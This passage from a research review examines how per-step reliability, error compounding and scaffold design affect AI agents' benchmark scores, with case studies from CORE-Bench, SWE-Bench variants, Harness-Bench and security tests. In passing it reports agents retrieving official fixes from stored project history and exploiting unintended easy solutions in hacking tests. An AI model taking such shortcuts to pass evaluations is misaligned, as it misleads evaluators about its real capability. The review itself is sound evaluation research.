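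Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ask instead how long a task an agent can complete. Under the same assumptions, the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate is the logarithm of that rate divided by the logarithm of the reliability per step. For a success rate of 50 per cent, this is about 7 steps at 90 per cent reliability, 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. Small improvements in reliability per step can therefore multiply the length of task an agent can finish. This is probably the best argument for expecting a small fix to have a large effect.

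Fixing slips has that effect only if slips cause most of the unreliability. Suppose each step carries a 5 per cent chance of a slip and, if the agent does not slip, a 5 per cent chance of a real error.

| Number of steps | Score before the fix | Runs that end in a slip | q | Score with every slip fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 33% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 51% | 14% | 7.7% |

Slips end more runs on the longer task, but fixing them turns fewer runs into successes, because even without slips the agent has many chances to make a real error. Although the score rises thirteenfold, the agent still fails more than 90% of the time.

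In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied similar reasoning to METR's results on 170 tasks, most of them technical. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing (the hazard rate) for each minute a human would need to do the task. Success then declines with task length as radioactive material decays with time, and the agent's 50 per cent time horizon is its half-life. If an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed on 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks, since doubling the length squares the success rate. In this model, a fix that halved the hazard rate would raise success on two-hour tasks from 25 to 50 per cent.

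The model also implies that an agent's 80 per cent time horizon is about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, and it used one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He said the results were only suggestive and might not hold for other sets of tasks.

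### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Later work cast doubt on the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a model that lets the hazard rate rise or fall, and the best fit for every AI model was a falling rate. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A falling rate would make it more likely that fixing a slip turns a near-miss into a success, because an agent that had already completed most of a task would be unlikely to fail on the rest. However, Hamilton warned that the data were limited and that his curve fitted no better than METR's.

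Ord raised a more basic problem with this inference in a footnote to his first paper. The hazard rate can appear to fall even when it is constant on every task, because the runs that survive are mostly on easier tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of work on half of all tasks, and a 30 per cent chance on the other half. It succeeds on 60 per cent of one-hour tasks and 45 per cent of two-hour tasks, so three quarters of the runs that survive the first hour also survive the second. The second hour therefore seems safer than the first, although the risk on any given task is the same in both.

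Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. A curve of success against task length that seems to show a falling hazard rate could also come from a constant or rising rate within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks help separate differences between tasks from changes within them. Zhao's results from such runs pointed to a rising rate for all five of the most capable models in an older release of METR's data, and for three of the five that could be tested in a newer one. But this reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one.

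Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step used the previous result. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. A second model showed a larger drop on longer chains. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for the second model. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of the short task.

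The finding matters for estimating q, although these were not agent tasks. An agent's results on short tasks may overstate how well it would handle the same steps in a long one. Repairing a run by starting the agent afresh from a correct intermediate result may also produce more successes than a fix that leaves the agent to do the whole task itself.

The time a task takes people may be a poor measure of an agent's exposure to failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. If each minute of human time carried the same risk of failure, an agent that succeeded on 90 per cent of two-minute tasks would succeed on only about 21 per cent of 30-minute ones.

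### Do errors cause more errors?

Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models answered without written reasoning, and most were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain an error.

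The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a controlled mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model saw in its history, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better but were still thrown off by their own mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy, while large models that answered directly managed no more than six. Adding numbers is much simpler than most agent work, and the scoring gave no credit for correcting a mistake, so these figures do not translate directly into lengths of real tasks.

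If making one error leads a model to make more, the way an evaluator fixes a slip may affect q. Repairing only the damage leaves the mistake in the transcript, where it can still influence the agent, while preventing the slip keeps it out.

Errors also cluster in real agent runs. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, agents got 3.0 per cent of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4 per cent wrong after an incorrect one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Part of this difference probably arises because hard tasks produce many errors, whether or not one error causes the next. Either way, the steps are not independent. If errors are concentrated in a minority of runs, multiplying the average reliability per step will underestimate the agent's success rate on long tasks.

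Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the simple calculation doesn't allow for. After a first mistake, the agents in this study still solved the task in 30.5 per cent of runs, with rates of 72 per cent in software engineering and 19 per cent in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, since a failing software test exposes an error the agent overlooked. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from 18.7 per cent of its wrong steps on two tests of multi-step tool use. That study counted corrected steps instead of solved tasks, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others.

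Recovery strongly affects q because a freed run will often contain further mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 per cent chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10 per cent of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25 per cent chance of recovering at each step, about 60 per cent survive, even though clean runs become contaminated just as often. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that helping an agent notice its mistakes could raise its score more than removing any one slip.

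Restarting an agent just before its mistake may not be enough to fix a failed run. Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs and identify the earliest fault that led to each failure. The typical fault occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. Claude judged that restoring the agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

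## When has a new scaffold turned failure into success?

Evaluators have several times raised a model's score sharply by changing the software around it and not the model itself. These cases are the strongest support for the elicitation claim because evaluators tested the change by running the agent again. The cases differ in how bad the original set-up was and in whether anyone reading the failed runs could have predicted the gain.

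### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code and data and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had built a scaffold for this test, CORE-Agent, which could run models from different companies under the same conditions.

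In late November 2025 the team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42 per cent with CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, and it scored 78 per cent. The team spent three days checking his result and confirmed it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the Claude Code run cost $87 and the two CORE-Agent runs of the same model cost $153 and $169, so higher spending does not explain the gain.

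Carlini's scaffold did much less for three older Claude models. The percentages imply 45 tasks, which gives the last column.

| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

Nearly all the scores on the leaderboard come from single runs. With 45 tasks, a single score has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so Opus 4.1 may not really have done worse with Claude Code, and the gain for Sonnet 4 could be partly luck. A difference of 16 tasks is much too large to be due to luck.

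The team said it was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much, but offered two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. The tuning hypothesis fits the table slightly better, since the two 4.5 models gained most. But the other hypothesis would explain why Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4.1, the model it replaced, when both used CORE-Agent. An evaluator could test the two hypotheses by deleting the detailed instructions from CORE-Agent and running Opus 4.5 again. A score near 78 per cent would mean that the instructions had been preventing the model from using an ability it already had, and that any developer could have recovered that ability by deleting them. If the score stayed near 42 per cent, the gain would depend on something in Claude Code, or on training that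 only Anthropic could provide.

Carlini also found faults in the grading. The benchmark's creators had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a statistical interval around their own results. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other tasks were open to more than one reasonable reading. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and accepted all of them. It also dropped a ninth task, because the data it required was no longer online. The score rose from 78 to 95 per cent, or from 35 of 45 tasks to 42 of 44. (These totals imply that one of the nine tasks already counted as solved.)

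The agent failed the remaining two tasks because, according to the team, it did not resolve conflicts between software packages and did not correctly identify the relevant results. These may be real limitations, but they account for very little of the apparent 58 per cent failure rate.

The rise from 42 to 95 per cent comes partly from the new scaffold and partly from corrected scoring. The leaderboard lists a corrected score only for the Claude Code run, so CORE-Agent's corrected score is unknown, but some of its right answers were probably marked wrong too. The safest measure of the new scaffold's effect is the rise from 42 to 78 per cent, since the same grader produced both scores.

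The team had not noticed the grading faults earlier because the best agents scored only about 20 per cent when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code often used a valid method that differed slightly from the intended one. It failed ten tasks at first, but only two still counted as failures after the check. As agents improve, a larger share of their remaining failures is likely to come from faults in the test.

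In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of analysing data on where genes are active in tissue, Opus 4.5 scored 38 per cent with a basic scaffold, 48 per cent with Claude Code and 62 per cent with a scaffold called Latch. The improvements came mainly on tasks that needed many steps and some programming.

### The largest gap on a software benchmark

The biggest effect in one study of software repair came from how the agent submitted its work. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) adapted 350 tasks from the SWE-Bench family, in which an agent must fix a reported fault in a real software project. They ran the model GLM 5.1 with OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose scaffold, in two ways. In the simpler version, the model had to write its solution as a patch, a text file that lists every changed line with its position and the lines around it. Small errors in the line numbers or spacing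 make a patch unusable, and 69 per cent of the patches could not be applied. This version scored 19.3 per cent.

The other version used the same model, tasks and tests, but the model edited the project's files with tools, and the evaluation software generated the patch from the edited files. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of patches failed to apply, and the score rose to 71.2 per cent. Both scores are averages over three runs.

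Such an error is a slip by any definition, because it has nothing to do with understanding the fault in the project and one fix works on every task. The fix also gives a rare measurement of how often slips become successes once corrected. It removed the error from about 68 per cent of runs and raised the score by 52 points, so roughly three quarters of those runs went on to succeed. That is higher than the 62 per cent of applied patches that were correct before the change, perhaps because a model works better when it edits real files than when it composes a patch from memory.

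This result is less impressive as evidence of hidden capability, because Zheng and colleagues built the simple version to show that their adapter was necessary, and nobody would choose it for serious work. When they compared seven complete scaffolds, all with the improved submission method, the differences were much smaller. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was about 10 points for GLM 5.1 and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three models, which scored 38.5 per cent with one scaffold and 62.8 per cent with another.

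One of the seven was a scaffold that a language model had repeatedly rewritten in response to its test results. The rewriting added between 3 and 7 points to the original scaffold's scores. However, the same tasks were used to guide the rewriting and to calculate the final score, so some of this gain may not carry over to new tasks. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating it as a fair comparison, and METR separates development tasks from test tasks to avoid this problem.

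Zheng and colleagues also found that in many tasks, an agent could look up the official fix in the project's stored history. After they deleted that history, none of eight models scored higher, and Opus 4.7 lost 8 points. A scaffold that lets an agent explore more freely can therefore raise its score by helping it find the answer. They removed the later history before comparing the scaffolds, but it may still have been available in older comparisons on these tasks.

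### One model that did badly with two scaffolds

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests office work, with 300 tasks such as cleaning sales data, collecting documents from applicants and reviewing expense claims. Each task has several parts, and a run's score is the weighted share of parts the agent completed correctly, or zero if the run broke a safety rule. The paper tests ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 of the tasks, with one run for each combination.

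For nine of the ten models, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with the OpenCode scaffold, 34.3 with Nanobot and 25.9 with Goose, a gap of 39.2 points between best and worst.

Part of Qwen's trouble with Goose seems to be a minor mistake. Yao and colleagues examined 261 of the Qwen runs with each scaffold and found that in Goose the model made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, nearly all of them to read a file. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, but in Goose an agent has to read them from the command line. Other models learned to use the command line, but Qwen often kept calling the missing tool.

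But this cannot explain most of the gap. The calls occurred on 33 tasks, and even if the right tool had raised Qwen's score from zero to full marks on all of them, its average would have risen by only about 13 points. In one of these runs, Qwen eventually got the information it needed but never wrote a plan and left six of the required files missing. With OpenCode, it had written the plan by its eighth request and then carried it out. In other Goose runs, it made the main decisions but then kept reconsidering the details without producing anything.

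The gap also depends on the measure. If only fully completed tasks count, Qwen's best and worst scaffolds are 16 points apart instead of 39, so much of the larger gap comes from partly finished work. GLM-5.3's average scores differed by only 8.5 points between scaffolds, but its gap in fully completed tasks was 13.5 points, almost as large as Qwen's.

### Security tests in 2024 and 2025

Several of the best-known examples come from tests of hacking ability, where underestimating a dangerous model could lead a developer to release it without enough protection. The models in these tests are long out of date.

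In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which included tests of whether a model could find flaws in small programs. No model did well, and Meta concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt this kind of work. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because it gave the model a whole program and required an answer in a fixed format, without letting it reason or try anything out first.

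Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model reason at length, browse the code, run its own scripts, watch the program run and check its answer automatically. The model could take up to 16 steps in each attempt. They also reran Meta's original prompt, which makes it possible to compare the two set-ups with equal numbers of attempts. On the first set of tests, the average scores, as a percentage of full marks, were:

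| Model | Meta's prompt, one attempt | Naptime, one attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 71% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 40% | 2% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 4% | 19% | 21% |

The commonly quoted rise from 5 to 100 per cent compares Meta's published score for GPT-4 Turbo with the model's best result over several attempts in Naptime. The extra attempts account for part of the rise, but with one attempt each, the score still rose from 2 to 71 per cent.

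The two weaker models gained almost nothing from the new scaffold on a single attempt. Glazunov and Brand suggested that a model needs a certain level of ability to use such an environment, because it has to chain several tool calls without a mistake. A vague prompt also accounted for some of the small models' failures. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explicitly telling the model to find and exploit a flaw in the program, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best-of-20 score rose from 26 to 72 per cent.

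Naptime helped much less on the second set of tests. GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 16 per cent, and it reached 76 per cent with 20 attempts in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand then found that many of the tasks had an unintended easy solution, and removing it lowered the score to 55 per cent. They had also improved the check for success, which raised the score with Meta's prompt too. With both changes and one attempt each, GPT-4 Turbo scored 26 per cent with Meta's prompt and 32 per cent in Naptime, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 27 per cent with Meta's prompt and 22 per cent in Naptime. Most of the rise from 16 to 76 per cent therefore came from the better check, the easy solution and the extra attempts.

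Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, applied a similar approach to InterCode-CTF. This is a set of 100 security exercises, at about high-school level, in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) excluded 15 tasks that were broken or needed resources the agent could not reach. With the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 30 per cent of the remaining 85 tasks in one attempt and 50 per cent within ten attempts. That scaffold allowed ten actions per task, showed the agent only its last five actions, and cut off every output after 500 characters.

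In the logs, agents often found the answer but ran out of turns before submitting it. They also wrote commands in the wrong format and called programs that weren't installed. Turtayev and colleagues gave the agent more turns and its full history, required a fixed output format, and installed the programs it had tried to use. They then had it write down its reasoning before each action, and added a planning step by a different model, o1-preview. The final agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks (95 per cent) within five attempts.

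Turtayev and colleagues compare this result with the 29 per cent that Google DeepMind had reported for the same benchmark. DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0, an older model from another company, on a slightly different set of tasks, so that comparison is weak evidence about scaffolds. The better baseline is GPT-4o's 50 per cent within ten attempts. That comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect either, because the stronger o1-preview made the agent's plans. But the agent still solved 79 tasks when GPT-4o made the plans instead, so o1-preview can't have contributed much.

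To see which changes mattered, the researchers removed one at a time from the finished agent. It solved eight fewer tasks without the fixed output format, four fewer when it went back to ten turns, and three fewer without the additional programs. These losses are small compared with the total gain, probably because an agent with more attempts, more turns and better reasoning can work around a missing program. Fixing only one of these problems in the original scaffold might have had a larger or smaller effect than removing the same fix from the finished agent.

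The models may have seen some of the answers in training. An agent built on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally submitted an answer that belonged to a different exercise, and a test for memorised answers was inconclusive. Memory alone would not explain why the same model did so much better with a new scaffold, but more attempts give a model more chances to recall an answer.

A few months later Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI systems, tested GPT-4o on 79 of these exercises with a more generous scaffold. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, used a language model to search the transcripts and group the reasons the agent got stuck. A common reason was that the agent tried to use software that was not installed. After they installed it, the solve rate over five runs per task rose from 68.6 to 78 per cent. In their summary, they credit the installed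 software alone, but according to their detailed account they also switched on internet access, which at least one task required.

Meng and colleagues then looked at the 11 tasks that the agent had still never solved. Four were broken, for example because the stored answer was wrong or because the task required looking at a picture, which the scaffold could not show the agent. The agent solved five of the other seven after what they call minor interventions. These were mostly task-specific hints, such as advice to look inside a particular file or to reconsider how some numbers were written. METR would class such failures as real limitations. On one task, the researchers edited the agent's own code three times before it stopped repeating a mistake that the prompt had warned it about. The agent failed the last two tasks despite every hint they tried.

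By late 2025, more capable models could do in one attempt about what GPT-4o had needed several attempts and weeks of work on the scaffold to achieve. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* lists single-run scores of 93.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 89.7 per cent for GPT-5.1 on 78 of the exercises.

### METR's tests of o1-preview

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview on its own sets of tasks and found it no better than the best public model it had already evaluated. But METR added that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities, because it had seen strong reasoning, rapid gains from small changes to the scaffold, and many failures that still looked fixable when its access ended.

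That December, a METR researcher said that a few days of work had substantially improved the model's performance as an agent, and that scaffolds such as AIDE had substantially improved its coding after its release. AIDE has a model write a program, test it and develop the most promising versions further. These remarks seem to support METR's caution, although the researcher gave no scores and AIDE is for a narrower range of work than METR's tests covered. The researcher had not seen "groundbreaking advancements" from better scaffolding in general.

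### Could anyone have predicted the gains?

The failed runs were clear warnings in some of these cases. When 69 per cent of patches cannot be applied, or agents keep calling programs that are not installed, an evaluator knows what to fix. METR's reading of o1-preview's failures was a similar warning. But the visible slips were a better guide to what needed fixing than to how much the score would rise. Counting every unusable patch as a success would have predicted a score of 88 per cent for GLM 5.1, 17 points too high. In the Palisade study, Turtayev and colleagues introduced a new way of reasoning alongside the changes that responded to slips, and they considered the new reasoning their most important improvement.

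The transcripts did not predict the rise in CORE-Bench scores. Kapoor and colleagues had found that tool errors on the benchmark were nearly as common in successful runs as in failed ones. Even afterward, the team could not say why Opus 4.5 did so much better in Claude Code. The best warning was that a new model had scored lower than its predecessor. A difference of four tasks proves little, but it was a reason to try a second scaffold.

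Meta's test left almost no text to examine because the model could not explain its answers. The partial credit that models earned was misleading. With 20 attempts at Meta's prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 2 per cent, so GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed much closer to success. In Naptime, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99 per cent. Glazunov and Brand explain that GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to Meta's prompt varied more, so some of them happened to meet the condition for half marks. The test's design was a better clue. Glazunov and Brand argue that if a human expert would need several rounds of reasoning and checking, the model should have the same opportunity, and anyone could have applied that rule before running any model.

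Much of the improvement in the most dramatic cases came from replacing a poor scaffold. Meta's test hardly had a scaffold, the simple version of OpenClaw made the model write patches by hand, and the original InterCode-CTF agent could see very little of its own work. In each case, the evaluators removed an obstacle that would have hampered a skilled person too. By contrast, Transluce began with a reasonable scaffold and gained about 9 points.

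CORE-Agent doesn't fit this pattern. It was a serious scaffold that had produced the best score on the leaderboard with Opus 4.1 only a few months earlier, and it was a poor one only for Opus 4.5. The team had assumed that it could use one scaffold for every model, but said after this result that the assumption might no longer hold. Anyone judging a near-miss therefore can't treat a scaffold's good results with earlier models as proof that it is adequate for the next one.

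### Which cases become well known

Most of these examples became known because the gain was large. Project Zero and Palisade both set out to show that published scores were too low, Transluce was introducing a product that finds such problems, and Carlini contacted the leaderboard team after getting a much higher score. People who spend a week on a scaffold and gain nothing have little reason to write about it, so we can't infer from these successes how often such efforts work, though this doesn't make the reported results wrong.

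Some less exciting results appear in print, usually deep inside a paper about something else. Turtayev and colleagues tried a more elaborate method that explored several approaches at once, but it did no better than their simpler agent. *SWE-Serve* (2026) includes a short check in which two leading models did no better in their developers' own scaffolds than in a very simple one. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports gains of 6 and 7 points from a new scaffold, which are useful but unlikely to be widely quoted. Even the post about CORE-Bench puts the 36-point gain first and the loss for Opus 4.1 further down.

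The reported effects of scaffolds also tend to grow when other papers repeat them. Kirgis and colleagues write that adding missing tools "frequently improves performance by over 10%", and cite two sources. One of these, the Transluce study, found a gain of 9.4 percentage points, which exceeds 10 per cent only relative to the original score. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a larger gap between scaffolds on Claw-SWE-Bench than Zheng and colleagues now report, and describes Harness-Bench as about a third of its present size. It probably relied on earlier versions of both papers.

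Comparing the best scaffold with the worst exaggerates the effect further, because even if seven scaffolds were equally good, one would come first and another last by chance. To estimate the gain from choosing a scaffold in advance, Yao and colleagues picked the best one for each model on some of their tasks, then compared it on the remaining tasks with a single scaffold for all the models. Choosing a scaffold for each model raised the share of fully completed tasks by only 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and left the average score almost unchanged.

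## How much does the scaffold matter in controlled comparisons?

Controlled comparisons show how much a new scaffold usually helps more reliably than famous successes do. Researchers keep the model and tasks the same, change only the scaffold, and report the difference whatever its size. Most such comparisons have found small average differences between competent scaffolds, but a few have found large ones.

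### METR's two experiments

In March 2024 METR compared how much an agent gained from its developer's post-training and from METR's own work on the scaffold. The test had 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard questions with web access. METR first ran versions of GPT-4 in one basic scaffold. The model scored 5 per cent (±2 points) before any post-training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30 per cent (±6 points).

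METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold, adding tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. It also had the model generate eight possible actions at every step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best one. The score rose to 38 per cent (plus or minus 6), but the gain was not statistically significant. With the same model, two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

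METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of post-training, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It may also understate how much scaffolds and fine-tuning can help, because METR had only limited access for fine-tuning and left many obvious techniques untried. The result is compatible with a true gain of 15 points, and METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

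In February 2026 METR tested whether commercial scaffolds would lengthen the time horizons it had measured with its own. For Opus 4.5, it compared Claude Code with its own ReAct scaffold, a simple loop of actions and results. For GPT-5, it compared Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold, with its Triframe scaffold, which has the model propose several actions, rate them and carry out the best. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

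METR tried to treat the commercial scaffolds fairly. It read transcripts from tasks on which they had done much worse, and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected over a stray space or line break. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed the estimate. Some of the remaining failures looked like behavior carried over from working with people. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. METR thought small changes, such as prompting the model not to give up early, might produce moderate gains.

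Switching to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 36 points but did not improve its performance on METR's tasks. The CORE-Bench result is therefore weak evidence of how much Claude Code helps the model in general.

### Same model, different scaffold

A researcher who runs each scaffold only once can't tell a small scaffold effect from ordinary variation between runs. To account for this variation, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, also reran set-ups with nothing changed. They tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, and four also attempted most of the others.

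No scaffold was consistently best. On the hard tasks, a rerun typically changed 13 per cent of outcomes between pass and fail. Switching scaffolds also changed 13 per cent, while switching models changed 26 per cent. On the larger set, Liu and Han could show with 90 per cent confidence that eight of twelve differences between two scaffolds on one model were no larger than 5 points.

Two other studies made similar comparisons without this control. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether developers' own scaffolds beat deepagents, a scaffold that works with any company's models. The agents attempted each of 80 tasks twice. The tasks came from private software projects and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models with three open-source scaffolds, once each, on 50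 command-line tasks.

| Model | Scaffolds compared | Tasks | Difference in success rate (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four models | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | about 400 to 445 | +0.2 | −0.9 to +1.2 (90%) |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's minus deepagents | 80 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 (95%) |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's minus deepagents | 80 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 (95%) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Goose minus OpenCode | 50 | −2 | −12 to +8 (95%) |
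| MiniMax M2.5 | Goose minus OpenCode | 50 | −8 | −18 to 0 (95%) |

Only the first row shows that two scaffolds are nearly equal on average. The other rows are consistent with no difference, but also with differences of 7 points or more. HarnessTax, a Berkeley study that Dickson (2026) describes in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, also found that the choice of scaffold changed success rates by only a few points. One exception is *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of programming video game logic, in which every model scored highest with Claude Code.

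Scaffolds affect cost much more than success. For one of Liu and Han's models, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. Vats and Golev measured a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task, although the scaffolds do not all count tokens in the same way.

The scaffold also affects how an agent fails. Vats and Golev found that with Goose, the two models stopped without a solution in 20 and 15 of their 50 runs each. With OpenHands they did so in 3 and 1, but they more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. Success rates were 48 and 38 per cent with Goose, and 50 and 46 per cent with OpenHands. An evaluator who saw Goose's failures might well try to stop the agent from giving up, but OpenHands already largely prevents that, and many of its runs still fail in other ways.

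How near-misses are scored can matter more than the scaffold. Arjmandi planned to count any run that reached the 20-minute limit as a failure. Instead, the grader tested whatever code existed at that point, and 22 of 81 such runs passed. Opus 4.8 with deepagents accounted for 11 of those passes. Under the original rule, it would have scored about 43 per cent instead of 50, and Anthropic's scaffold would have seemed to lead by almost 6 points.

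### Learning from failed games

These studies compare finished scaffolds, but an evaluator who sees a near-miss usually plans to read the failed runs, fix what went wrong and try again. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested a version of this plan in which the models did the engineering.

Lehmann and Vahdati used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games played on coloured grids. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Each model wrote its own scaffold, played five development games with it, studied the records and revised the scaffold twice. Lehmann and Vahdati then ran every version on those five games and on 20 others whose results the model had never seen. They carried out the whole process three times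 for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, which produced 27 separate scaffolds.

After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the new ones (95 per cent interval −1.44 to 7.35). Scores on the two sets had started at about the same level (26 and 25 points). The development games therefore overstated the improvement by 5.62 points (interval 1.78 to 9.77). On the new games, 15 of the 27 scaffolds improved and 12 got worse.

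Each of the models' 54 revisions addressed at least one problem in the records of play, and every revised scaffold passed basic functional checks. One revision dealt with runs that hit a limit on decisions and used memory poorly, and the score on new games rose from 29 to 54. Another simplified how the scaffold used the model's memory, which cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score fell from 44 to 22. Some of this variation is chance, since ten evaluations of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of 4 points. But when Lehmann and Vahdati repeated the evaluation for one large gain and one large loss, both scores moved in the same direction as before.

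The models never chose to keep an old version, which was part of the problem. If they had used whichever version scored best on the development games, the average gain on new games would have been 4.53 points (0.81 to 8.68). Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. The study covers one benchmark and two rounds of revision, and skilled engineers might do better. It still supports METR's practice of developing fixes on one set of tasks and measuring them on another, because a developer who looked only at the five development games would have expected three times the actual gain.

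### Why some gains are so large

If competent scaffolds usually differ by a few points, jumps of 30 to 70 points need another explanation. Many of the largest jumps occurred because the starting setup was poor, as in Meta's hacking test and the scaffold that made a model write patches by hand. Most of the rest probably occurred because particular models and scaffolds were poorly matched.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two scaffolds for a model that could see only 20,480 tokens at a time, a limit that a programming agent quickly reaches. One scaffold supplied the whole conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the space filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second scaffold raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 of 169 tasks, and the same changes also helped three other models. *An Empirical Study of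 Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Managing the conversation helped most when the limit was low, mainly by keeping runs from exceeding it, and helped less as the limit rose.

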